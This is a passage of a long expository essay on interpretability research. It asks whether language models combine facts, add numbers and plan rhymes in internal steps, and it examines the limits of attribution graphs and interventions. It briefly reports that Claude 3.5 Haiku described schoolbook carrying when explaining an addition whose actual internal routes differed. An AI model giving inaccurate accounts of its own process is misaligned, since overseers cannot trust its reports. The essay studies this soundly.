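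Balesni and colleagues therefore invented the facts. In one of their 693 chains, Russ is married to Hay, who comes from a city named Showing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these chains. Each fact appeared in 30 phrasings, and the two facts of a chain were in separate documents. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the single facts. No document connected the first person in these 243 chains with the city, so the models had no direct association between the two to recall.

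All four models learned the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write down the middle step, but did no better than chance when they had to answer directly. The two open models gave correct answers no higher probability than randomly shuffled ones.

One possible reason is the order of the layers. A model has to find Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than the one where it looks up her birthplace, because the computation only moves forward through the layers. If order were the only obstacle and models stored facts evenly across their layers, accuracy would be around 50%, because the order would be right about half of the time. Balesni and colleagues tried to fix the order by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the second facts into higher ones, but the model still couldn't combine them. Rewarding the model during training for representing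 the spouse internally didn't help either.

This evidence seems to support the sceptic, but the result changed when only one of the facts was new. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that Scala is the favourite programming language of a fictional person named Nadia Hassan-Virtanen. The model had already learned some facts about Scala, including that Martin Odersky created it. The researchers could then ask it for the creator or release year of Nadia's favourite language.

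Over 17 sets of invented facts of this type, the model learned more than 99% of the new facts and knew about 65% of the old ones. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing the middle step, which was clearly above chance. If it had succeeded whenever it knew both facts, the figure would have been about

0.99 × 0.65 = 64%

so it managed around a third of that. This is unreliable reasoning, but a shortcut doesn't explain it, because no text connected Nadia with Odersky.

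Taking two steps here means following one link from Nadia to Scala and another from Scala to Odersky. Both links can be ordinary learned associations. A sceptic could point out that training created the first link and that the second already existed, which is true but consistent with the model taking two steps.

Accuracy was also above zero when the two invented facts appeared in the same training document. That result is more ambiguous, because Russ and Showing appear close together in the document and the model could learn to associate them directly. The models could also combine two facts given in the prompt when these were mixed with facts from ten unrelated chains. In that case, the model can use attention to find both facts in the text and doesn't have to retrieve either from memory.

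### Why the second fact needs practice

Karmim and colleagues trained models from scratch, which let them control everything the models read. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people and gave each person a friend and an enemy. A model with 124 million parameters, trained only on single facts, correctly answered 97% of direct questions about a group of people the researchers had set aside. It correctly answered about 1% of questions like "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?", and models up to six times as large did no better.

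The researchers then added two-hop sentences about the rest of the population. When these sentences left out the friend's name, accuracy on two-hop questions about those people rose to 54%. A mixture of formats, including structured lists of facts and sentences that named the friend, raised it to 76%. Adding only sentences that named the friend had no effect. Accuracy for the people set aside never exceeded 2%, and the models failed on three-hop questions about both groups.

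This looks a lot like shortcut learning. A sentence that gives the birthday of Zinedine's friend without naming the friend links Zinedine directly to the date, so a model could answer from that link alone. Karmim and colleagues also suspect that their extra sentences taught associations specific to those people rather than a reusable way to combine facts.

But friendships in this experiment never crossed between the two groups, so it can't show which of the two facts needs the extra exposure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the two facts separately in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer on arbitrary facts about symbols, so nothing learned from ordinary text could explain the results. The model learned every fact, but its two-hop training examples used only some of them. In the table, "practised" facts are the ones used in those examples.

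| First fact | Second fact | Result on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training |
| Unpractised | Practised | Improves later in training |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance |

The model could combine two facts it had never seen paired, which it couldn't have done by memorising pairs. It could do this only if it had already used the second fact as a second step.

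Zhang and colleagues traced the reason to which layers look up each fact. For a single-fact question, the model's lower layers find the answer and the upper layers convert it into an output. For a two-hop question, the lower layers find the middle entity, and the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which they have never learned to do for unpractised facts. Consistent with this, a simple linear map from layer 5 to the final layer worked almost perfectly on single facts but noticeably worse on two-hop questions.

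They also tested whether the middle entity matters. At layer 5, they replaced the model's representation of that entity with one taken from a different fact about the same entity. If the model had learned a separate representation of the entity for each question, this swap should have made the answer wrong, and early in training it did. Later in training, the model increasingly gave the right answer despite the swap, and this change happened at about the same time as the model began to answer new two-hop questions. Replacing the representation with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model's answers did depend on it.

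The failed attempt to put Llama 3's second facts into higher layers may still fit this account. Those layers learned the facts from questions that named the middle person. In a two-hop question, they would have to start from a person the model had just worked out, and the model may represent that person differently. Balesni and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their results. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers on internal representations instead of words, the model improved on two-hop questions with unpractised second facts. It also learned all four combinations when they ran the text through the same layers twice, which made whatever it had learned for the first lookup available for the second.

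Their table may also explain the success with Nadia and Scala, which Balesni and colleagues found surprising and left for future work. In those questions, the new fact came first and the second was an old fact about a programming language. Ordinary text gives a model many chances to use such a fact about a language it has only inferred. Haiku has probably had at least as much practice using the link between Texas and Austin. If so, its success on the Dallas question is compatible with the failures on invented facts, because a model that can take two steps with familiar facts can't necessarily combine every pair of facts it knows.

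The sceptic is right that what models can combine depends heavily on what was in their training text. The claim that models only recall associated answers holds up less well, because Llama 3 and the symbol model both gave correct answers that their training text had never connected to the question.

### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic allows a similar comparison, because a model could in principle memorise "36 + 59 = 95" instead of calculating the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku splits the calculation between two routes.

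One route approximates the sum. Features for numbers close to the two being added lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to a feature for sums near 92. The other route handles only the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding such numbers, which activates another for sums ending in 5. The last-digit addition feature acts like an entry in a lookup table, and the researchers compare it to the addition table many people memorize.

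The model needs both routes to get the answer. Many numbers end in 5, and many lie near 92, but 95 is the closest to 92 that ends in 5. This method works as long as the estimate is within 5 of the true sum. If the model relied only on these two routes, a larger error in the estimate should make the answer wrong by exactly ten. For example, an estimate of 88 would lead to 85.

The last step resembles the toy calculation for "rabbit", where cues from sound and meaning added up to favour one word. Here, though, the model first has to work out the cues, because they aren't properties of the words in the prompt. For example, "ends in 5" is true of neither 36 nor 59.

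A model can therefore carry out a computation with several steps using memorised pieces. There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, but a table of last digits needs only 100 entries. The entry for 6 and 9, if used for either order, applies to 200 of those sums. By combining these entries with a rough estimate of the total, the model can answer sums it has never seen. A sceptic can fairly call the entries statistics, since each is a learned association, but the answer depends on the model using the output of one as the input to the next.

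When someone asked the model how it got 95, its explanation was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. But the attribution graph for its answer contained the same two routes as before. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence about the steps it takes internally.

Longer calculations require the model to keep an intermediate result without writing it. Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. According to the attribution graph, the features for "4 + 5" make the model more likely to write "9", but they also activate features that use 9 in the multiplication when the prompt requires another step.

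The tool from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* finds intermediate results in the order of the calculation. Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The number 21 reaches the top of the tool's list about 71% of the way through the model, 42 a little later, and 49 only in the last layers. Activation patching showed that the same depths mattered for the answer, which suggests that the tool was not just picking up numbers that play no part in the calculation.

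### The same addition in a journal citation

Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for "6 plus 9" is active in tables of astronomical measurements as well as in sums. In one table, the observation period begins at minute 6 and the previous ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicts an end at minute 45, although the table contains no instruction to add. If the feature belonged to a memorised sum, it should appear only in sums.

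Their most detailed example is a citation of an article in the journal Polymer, volume 36. The model has to predict the year. If volume 1 appeared in 1960, the year of any volume is

1959 + volume number

which gives 1995 for volume 36. The model's attribution graph for this citation contains five features from the ordinary sums, including "6 plus 9". They combine with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in a year ending in 0.

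The model might still have memorised the citation, or learned that Polymer 36 often appears next to 1995. To test this, the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9". The prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. By the formula above, 1998 is the correct year for volume 39, whose last digit is 9.

As with Sacramento, the swap can't measure how much a memorised citation also contributes. But the last-digit table explains why the model predicts 1998 rather than any other wrong year, which a memorised citation doesn't. Suppressing the original feature had only a weak direct effect on the output and changed the prediction mainly through the features for the sum and the answer, as we would expect if the addition is one step among several. Lindsey and colleagues don't yet know how the model recognises that a citation or a table of measurements calls for addition.

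## What can the tools not see?

Planning and late lookup both depend on attention heads attending to the right earlier position at the right time. Much of the evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku comes from attribution graphs, which show what a head copied from one position to another, but not why it attended to the first.

### Attention copied from the original run

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how the graphs work. For each prompt, they replace the model's MLP layers with transcoder features. They keep the attention heads, but record how much attention each head paid to each position when the original model read the prompt, and treat those weights as constants. This turns the direct effect of one feature on another into a simple product:

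effect of feature s on feature t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight adds up the direct routes from s to t through the residual stream and the attention heads. The graph leaves out any effect that changing s would have on where a head attends.

One of their prompts is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph links the first "Sally" to the answer but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list, without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found many prompts where this gap made their graphs "essentially useless".

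Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their antonym example, though not in their poem example. Asked in French for the opposite of "petit", Haiku answers "grand". The "antonym" features seem to produce this answer partly by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to, an effect the researchers call "invisible to our current approach".

In the poem, a graph can show information moving to the end of the line from the line break. It could equally show a sound moving there from "grab it", so late lookup would leave a trace. But the graph can't explain why a head attended to either position. The "rabbit" features may have drawn its attention to the line break, or it may attend to line breaks in any poem. This weakens both the planning and late-lookup readings, because both make claims about why a head attends to an earlier position.

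Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention patterns fixed in their interventions, where the resulting error is more one-sided. Suppose a model normally uses rhyme information stored at the line break but attends to the rhyme word when that information is missing, as Gemma3 27B may do. If researchers remove the stored information while holding attention fixed, the attention heads can't switch to the rhyme word, so the line break looks more necessary than it is.

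Lindsey and colleagues used the same patching technique, but their description doesn't mention attention. If they held attention fixed in the poem experiments, late lookup may contribute more to the carrot couplet than their results suggest. This objection is weaker for the experiments in which Haiku rewrote the whole line, because there was no earlier attention pattern to copy for the new words.

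### Tracing why a head attends

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, presented a way to fill the gap. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, each with an activity z and a direction d, the attention score (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) splits into contributions from pairs of features:

score(i, j) = Σₐ Σ_b zₐ z_b (Q dₐ) · (K d_b) + terms for biases and errors

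Here a runs over the features at position i and b over those at position j. A large positive term identifies a pair of features that made the head more likely to attend. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each link in the graph. To make this manageable, they use sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, but this makes links through MLP layers nonlinear, so those links may hold only for the prompt studied.

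With this method, the researchers could explain the "Aunt Sally" example. The important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in the calculation that sets attention, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

They also recovered much of the missing step in the antonym circuit. "Opposite" features at the end of the prompt help some attention heads attend to "petit", and inhibiting those features made Haiku predict synonyms such as "faible". In the multiple-choice question, heads attend to the option that carries "correct answer" features. How Haiku works out that 1945 is correct remains unclear, because the graph doesn't explain enough of the activity behind those features.

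The case most relevant to the dispute is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. The researchers found no clear evidence that Haiku first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the question, as they had expected. Instead, some attention heads respond when the two concepts match, as with "banana" and "yellow", and others when they clash, as with "banana" and "red". Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads seem to help Haiku check that 18 + 5 = 23, again without clear signs that it calculates the sum first.

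This result favours the statistical explanation for these questions. The model uses attention to apply a learned association between bananas and yellow, without the intermediate step the researchers had expected. The result doesn't undermine the Dallas finding, where replacing the intermediate step changed the answer, but it is a good reason not to assume such steps when the graph doesn't explain attention.

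The "Sally" experiment also shows how freezing attention can distort an intervention. To stop Haiku from repeating the name, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of its heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

Positions compete for a head's attention, and the method doesn't automatically show why a head attends to one over another. This limit would matter for a poem, where a head might attend to the line break over "grab it". Kamath and colleagues don't include the couplet among their examples. More recently, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for studying individual attention heads.

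### Errors, shortcuts and hand-made groups

The transcoder is also an imperfect copy of the MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues tested one on an 18-layer research model, using only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. When the transcoder replaced the MLP layers, the model's top prediction stayed the same for 50% of these tokens.

In an attribution graph, the researchers add whatever activity the transcoder missed as "error nodes". The output then matches the original model's exactly, but only because of these nodes. An error node has no inputs, so the researchers can't trace the computation back any further. In one case, a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't tell what triggered the model's refusal.

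A couplet is much closer to the text on which Lindsey and colleagues trained the transcoder. Even so, error nodes could hide planned words in the half of the poems where the researchers found none. Error nodes could also hide steps of a late lookup, so they don't favour either reading.

A cross-layer transcoder could also make the model's reasoning look too simple, because its features can write to every later layer and so can skip steps that the model takes. In a graph for an analogy about capital cities, the average path from prompt to answer had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The separate transcoders showed "Copenhagen" features activating a "Denmark" feature, which then reinforced them, but the cross-layer transcoder didn't show this interaction.

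Haiku's apparent shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" could partly be an artefact of this kind. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that cross-layer transcoders make such long-range links more prominent. This limitation favours the claim that models reason in steps, though the shortcut could still be real.

Researchers also have to decide which features belong together. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A box labelled "say 'during'" in a diagram would therefore have to be a group of more specific features that someone combined by hand.

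Labels can be wrong too. Based on examples of text, the researchers thought a feature for "6 plus 9" represented sums ending in 5. They caught such mistakes by checking features on every two-digit sum, but they can't check a feature labelled "rabbit" that way. In the rabbit couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found a late feature that usually fires just before "rabbit" but makes that word less likely and the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely.

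Ameisen and colleagues reply that even imperfect labels reveal a lot of structure, and that interventions can test whether a group has the expected effect. The main uncertainty left by the labels is whether Haiku stores the specific word "rabbit" at the line break or a more general theme.

Lindsey and colleagues' method succeeded on about a quarter of prompts, but that rate doesn't measure how often Haiku plans. As the multiple-choice example shows, an uninformative graph doesn't mean that the model used a simple association. However, Ameisen and colleagues say they focused on cases where the choice of where to attend wasn't the interesting part of the computation. That choice is central to late lookup, so their method probably makes late lookup harder to find. This gives some support to the statistical reading of how common planning is, but it isn't evidence about whether Haiku planned the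 carrot couplet.

### What an intervention can confirm

Interventions in the original model are the main reply to these doubts, but some are less independent of the graphs than they seem. Lindsey and colleagues choose a layer and hold the model's activity up to that layer at the altered values. Nothing else up to that layer can react, so the direct effects on other features are guaranteed to match the graph. After that layer, the graph's predictions can fail, because mechanisms it missed may overwhelm the predicted effect or a predicted chain of effects may not exist.

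For this reason, the researchers rely most on changes in the model's output. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened, but part of that drop may have followed automatically, depending on the layers involved. The change in the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" did not follow automatically. The main results on the couplet are also changes in the words Haiku writes, so this problem hardly affects them.

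Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more broadly. The influence a graph assigned to one feature over another had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. One layer after a change, activity in the replacement model and the original model shifted in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The researchers conclude that their descriptions may be accurate only at a coarse level. They also typically tried interventions at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect, which helps show what a feature can do but tends to exaggerate its usual influence.

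Steering features beyond their normal activity raises a similar concern. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced antonym features with synonym features, the model's answer changed once the synonym features reached about four times their natural activity. The threshold was similar in English, French and Chinese, which suggests that the intervention acted on a shared mechanism and didn't just disrupt the model, but the features were still far outside their normal range.

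Strong suppression can also give results that look more meaningful than they are. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for numbers ending in 6, and Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Doing the same to the features for 9 should then have produced 92, as if it had added 6 to 6, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into such patterns.

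This concern weakens both readings, because it applies to Hanna and Ameisen's evidence for late lookup in Qwen-3 as well as to the "green" injections.

### Can several explanations fit one network?

Even error-free tools might not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm can compute this by checking for "A or B, but not both", or for "A without B, or B without A". The two methods always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

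The researchers first looked for parts of the network that could do the task alone, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these parts as a logical operation. On average, each part had about 536 interpretations that fitted its activity, or

85 × 535.8 ≈ 45,543

in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and using interventions to check whether the network implemented them. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

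Across networks of different sizes, fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one interpretation of its parts. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but didn't solve the problem.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that, despite their result, an explanation may not have to be unique if it lets researchers predict and control the model. They accept that tiny networks differ greatly from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

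This weakens confidence in any detailed account of how a model rhymes, including the late-lookup account. The planning reading doesn't require a unique circuit, though, because many different circuits could contain an early representation with the effects that planning requires.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, go further. They examine causal abstraction, the idea that a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's activity has the same effect as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm. To test this, researchers need a reversible function φ that translates the activity h into the algorithm's steps. They then change one step and translate back:

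new activity = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with one step replaced)

The paper proves that if φ can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activity. The activity therefore contains all the information about the input, so φ itself can perform the algorithm's computation.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with untrained language models, whose parameters were still random. The task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". Their translation matched the algorithm's predictions in 100% of interventions.

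The main reply, also in the paper, is that the problem doesn't arise if φ has to be linear. The rhyme experiments leave researchers much less freedom than an unrestricted φ. Steering adds a fixed direction, and a full swap copies all the activity at a position without translating it. Anthropic's researchers also trained their transcoder to imitate MLP layers, not to support a theory of rhyming.

A model may store some information in ways that linear methods miss, so a linear probe or steering vector could fail to find a plan that exists. This possibility slightly weakens some negative findings about planning, but not those from full swaps, such as Ma and Rui's.

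### Interpretable features in untrained models

Random networks also raise doubts about feature labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters. For a sample of features, a language model described the text that activated each one, then used that description to judge which marked tokens in other examples really activated the feature.

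In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, especially at larger sizes. They worked little better than chance when the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random embedding. A random network can therefore produce features that look interpretable, as long as it receives the same word in the same form each time. The researchers suspect that such a network preserves, and perhaps amplifies, structure already in its input.

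However, features in random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while those in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range, as features for abstract concepts would. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that sparse autoencoders find anything extra in trained models. They tested sparse autoencoders, not the transcoders used on Haiku.

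The result weakens arguments that rely on a feature's label, but it doesn't make word association a better explanation of the couplet. The "rabbit" feature was active at a line break, before "rabbit" had appeared anywhere in the text. If it had been active only on the word "rabbit", it might have been no more informative than a feature from a random network. Jacopin also found that his randomised copy of Gemma 2 2B didn't come close to reproducing the effects of steering.

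## Which experiments would tell the readings apart?

An experiment can help settle this dispute only if the two readings predict different results. The table below gives their predictions for five tests on couplets. For the statistical reading, it uses the strongest version, multi-step late lookup.

The predictions assume that any plan sits at the line break, as Lindsey and colleagues reported for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

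| Test | Planning reading predicts | Late lookup predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the rhyme word from the second line, but leave the line break readable | The model still rhymes | The model stops rhyming |
| Turn down an active candidate, such as "rabbit", by a normal amount | The last word and some earlier words change | Neither changes |
| Use a first line whose topic suggests a word that doesn't rhyme | The line leads naturally to a rhyme | The line follows the topic, then ends on a rhyme that fits less well |
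| Regenerate the last word without the first line | The rhyme returns more often than the topic can explain | The rhyme returns only as often as the topic can explain |
| Change the rhyme, but freeze attention or MLP layers at chosen positions | Freezing the line break protects the earlier words from the change | Only freezing near the end of the line matters |

### Hiding the rhyme word

Researchers can block attention from one token to another with attention knockout, a method from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). They set a head's score for one position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes that position's weight zero, so the head copies nothing from it.

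Geva and colleagues used attention knockouts, which block attention between chosen positions, on sentences like "Beats Music is owned by". When they stopped the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%. Activation patching can show that a position contains useful information, and a knockout also shows which later positions take that information from it directly.

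Researchers would block attention from every token in a couplet's second line to the first line's rhyme word. The line break could still attend to the rhyme word, and the second line could still attend to the line break. Researchers would also have to block attention to any comma between the rhyme word and the line break, since it might carry the sound. They would need to block more than one layer, because the information could otherwise get through in another. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) gives this kind of leakage as its reason for blocking several layers.

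If the model stopped rhyming, the claim that the line break holds a usable plan would be hard to defend. If it kept rhyming, it could not be relying on fetching the sound directly from the rhyme word, but it might still fetch the sound from the line break only when it reaches the end of the line.

A second run could check this by hiding both positions from only the first half of the second line. If late lookup is right, the model never prepares for the rhyme during that half, so hiding the rhyme from it shouldn't affect how well the line leads up to its ending.

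Blocking attention can also disrupt a model in ways that have nothing to do with rhyme. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) controls for this by blocking other kinds of connections in the same layers. For a couplet, researchers could compare hiding the rhyme word with hiding an unimportant word in the first line. Blocked attention also moves to other positions, as *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) points out, so hiding the rhyme word may make the model rely on the line break more than it normally does.

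Maar and colleagues have already run a version of this test on Gemma3 27B. The model kept rhyming when they hid either position alone. They then removed the first line and had the model regenerate the last words of the lines it had written. The intended rhyme still returned often, and most often when the model had been able to read both positions. Both positions may therefore contribute to how well the line sets up its rhyme.

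### Turning a candidate down by a normal amount

Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break would be more convincing if its activity stayed within the range that the model normally produces. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe a scale for this. Suppose a feature has activity a in one prompt and b in a matched prompt that calls for a different output. If researchers set the activity to v, the dose is

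λ = (2v − a − b) / (a − b)

A dose of 1 leaves the feature unchanged, and a dose of −1 gives it the value from the other prompt. Doses between these are in the natural range.

In an invented example, the "rabbit" feature has activity 6 in the carrot couplet and 0 in a similar couplet with another rhyme. If these count as doses of +1 and −1, setting the feature to −6 is a dose of −3, and multiplying it by −3, as Hanna and Ameisen did with rhyme features in Qwen-3, is a dose of −7. Ahmad and colleagues studied true-or-false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that other components responded almost linearly to doses in the natural range, between −1 and +1. Beyond −1, the response levelled off. Very strong suppression is therefore a poor guide to what a feature normally does.

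For couplets, researchers would take a random sample of poems in which a candidate feature is active at the line break. They would set that feature to its value in a matched poem and have the model write the whole next line. As a control, they would do the same to equally active features at the line break that are unrelated to the rhyme.

If suppressing the candidate rhyme changed both the last word and the words leading up to it more than the control did, that would count against late lookup. If only the last word changed, the model would have stored a rhyme but not used it to choose the earlier words. If nothing changed, that would count against planning, though other features might have stored the same rhyme.

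### Separating the rhyme from the expected word

In the carrot couplet, both the topic and the sound favour "rabbit". A first line such as "He pulled a carrot up and wiped it clean" would separate the two, because "carrot" still suggests "rabbit" but the rhyme requires a word like "green" or "seen". If the model still ended the second line with "rabbit", its choice would reflect the topic rather than the rhyme.

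Researchers could have a model complete couplets whose topic and rhyme conflict, and use couplets whose topic and rhyme agree as a control. A large model will probably rhyme in both cases, so the words before the rhyme are more informative. Under late lookup, where the model picks the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, it might begin "His hunger was like a starving" and then have to choose between "queen" and "teen". A model that had picked its ending first could choose earlier words to suit it. People who don't know the purpose of the experiment could rate how well each last word fits its line. A much worse fit when topic and rhyme conflict would count against planning, and an equally good fit would count against late lookup. This evidence would be fairly weak, though, because a model with a large vocabulary may often find a suitable word at the last moment.

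Invented words allow a stricter test of direct association. A prompt could define "drough" as rhyming with "cow" and "blead" as rhyming with "snow", then end the first line with "drough". A second version would swap the two definitions, which changes the correct rhyme but keeps the same words in the prompt. If the model followed the definitions, it couldn't be relying on a stored link between "drough" and any real word. Late lookup could still explain this, since the model might work out the sound from the prompt only when it has to produce the rhyme.

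These prompts would also make activation patching more precise. Even closely matched words such as "fright" and "fear" differ slightly in meaning, while the two versions of "drough" would differ only in their stated sound. Swapping the activations at the line break between the two prompts would test whether that sound alone can change the ending of the next line and the words before it.

### Regenerating the ending after an intervention

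Maar and colleagues' regeneration test shows that lines tend to lead towards their rhymes, but the topic of the first line could explain this. To control for topic, researchers could have the model write two sets of second lines for the same first lines, one normally and one with its candidate rhymes weakened at the line break. They would then remove the first line and the last word of the second, and have the unaltered model finish each second line.

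If the candidates had guided the earlier words, the original rhyme sound should return more often in the normal lines. Equal rates in both sets would count against planning. The comparison should count every word with the right sound, because a line that originally led to "rabbit" might now lead to "habit". Turning down "rabbit" could also make the line less about animals, so a control should turn down another feature for that topic, one unrelated to the rhyme.

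Removing two, three or four words instead of one would show how early the preparation begins. If the effect disappeared when two words were removed, that would suggest the model had prepared only a short phrase.

### Freezing attention and MLP layers in turn

Researchers can also change the rhyme word while holding some of the model's components at their original values. The second line has to stay the same in every run, because the components would have no original values for newly written words. At each position in the line, researchers would measure how the change affects the odds of one next word over another.

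If the effect survives when attention weights are frozen, it comes from what the heads copied, not where they attended. If it disappears when MLP outputs are frozen, those layers had to transform the copied information. Geva and colleagues separated the two kinds of component similarly, by setting their outputs to zero over ten consecutive layers. The early MLP layers were mainly responsible for adding facts about a subject, and attention heads later extracted the answer. Those heads often stored the link between subject and answer in their own weights, so an effect that passes through attention isn't always simple copying.

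Both readings involve attention and MLP layers, so finding that either accounts for a large share of the effect wouldn't settle the dispute. The position of the effect matters more. If freezing the MLP layers at the line break stopped a new rhyme from influencing the middle of the next line, that would be strong evidence that the model had prepared something at the line break. If freezing them had an effect only near the end of the next line, late lookup would be the better explanation. The control would be to freeze the same layers at another word in the first line.

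The shares may also add up to more than 100%. In Gemma2 9B, for example, Maar and colleagues recovered most of a steering effect from two attention heads and nearly all of it from later MLP layers. These shares overlap because the heads pass the rhyme to those layers.

### When two routes back each other up

Researchers use causal mediation analysis to measure how much of an effect passes through a particular intermediate step. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes attention knockout as one form of it. The following example uses knockouts to hide the rhyme word, the line break or both from the second line, and its numbers are invented.

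| The second line can read | Rhyme rate | Log odds of a rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Both positions | 80% | 1.39 |
| Only the line break | 70% | 0.85 |
| Only the rhyme word | 75% | 1.10 |
| Neither position | 10% | −2.20 |

The total effect is 80 − 10 = 70 percentage points. Hiding the rhyme word leaves 60 of those points, so a researcher could say that the line break accounts for 60/70, or 86%, of the effect. Hiding the line break instead removes only 5 points, so another researcher could say that it accounts for 5/70, or 7%. Both would be right, because the line break alone can produce most of the effect, but hiding it makes little difference when the model still has access to the rhyme word.

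The losses from hiding each position add up to only 10 + 5 = 15 points, much less than 70. The model needs the rhyme sound only once, so each route can make up for the loss of the other.

Percentages can exaggerate this pattern, because a rate near its maximum has little room to rise. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends a continuous measure that isn't close to its limit, along with matched controls on examples that the researchers didn't use to choose the heads. In log odds, the total effect here is 3.58 and the two losses add up to 0.83, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the gap.

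A small loss also doesn't always mean that the model switched to a backup. Ahmad and colleagues found that components which seemed to compensate for a missing signal had often been counteracting that signal in the intact model, and counteracted it less when it was weakened. This was true of 52 of the 81 directions that the intervention could reach. If rhyming works similarly, hiding the line break might also weaken something that normally makes the rhyme less likely.

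Features that carry a small share of the total influence can also decide which word the model writes. Hanna and Ameisen calculated how much of the total influence on the choice of article passed through features for the planned noun. The share was larger when Qwen-3 correctly wrote "an" than when it failed to, but it was never large. They suggest that much of the rest passed through features that make both "a" and "an" more likely, which are needed to produce an article but don't determine which one.

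### Swapping what should be interchangeable

Ma and Rui suggest another method, causal scrubbing, to test whether Gemma-3-27B normally uses the rhyme information at the line break or responds to it only after a swap. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced the method, which tests an explanation of a model's behaviour by replacing activity that should be interchangeable if the explanation is correct. For example, if a component only detects whether a number is even, replacing its activity for one even number with its activity for another shouldn't change the output (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, 2024).

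Three claims about the line break would allow different replacements:

- If it carries the rhyme only passively, activity from any other couplet should work equally well.
- If the model uses a rhyme sound stored there, the replacement has to come from a couplet with the same rhyme.
- If the model uses the specific word "rabbit", the other couplet must also be heading for "rabbit".

In each case, the replacement should change neither the rhyme nor how well the earlier words prepare for it. Ma and Rui already test the claim about passive carrying by swapping between different rhymes, and the claim clearly fails only in Gemma-3-27B. Swapping between couplets with the same rhyme would avoid a weakness of those experiments, because the line break and the rhyme word would still agree.

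The full method is much stricter. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), it replaces activity along every connection in the network, including those inside the proposed mechanism. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that even its circuits from models with unusually few connections did not fully meet this standard. An explanation of rhyming could therefore fail the standard because it is incomplete, even if it is right about the plan.

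### When a reading stops being testable

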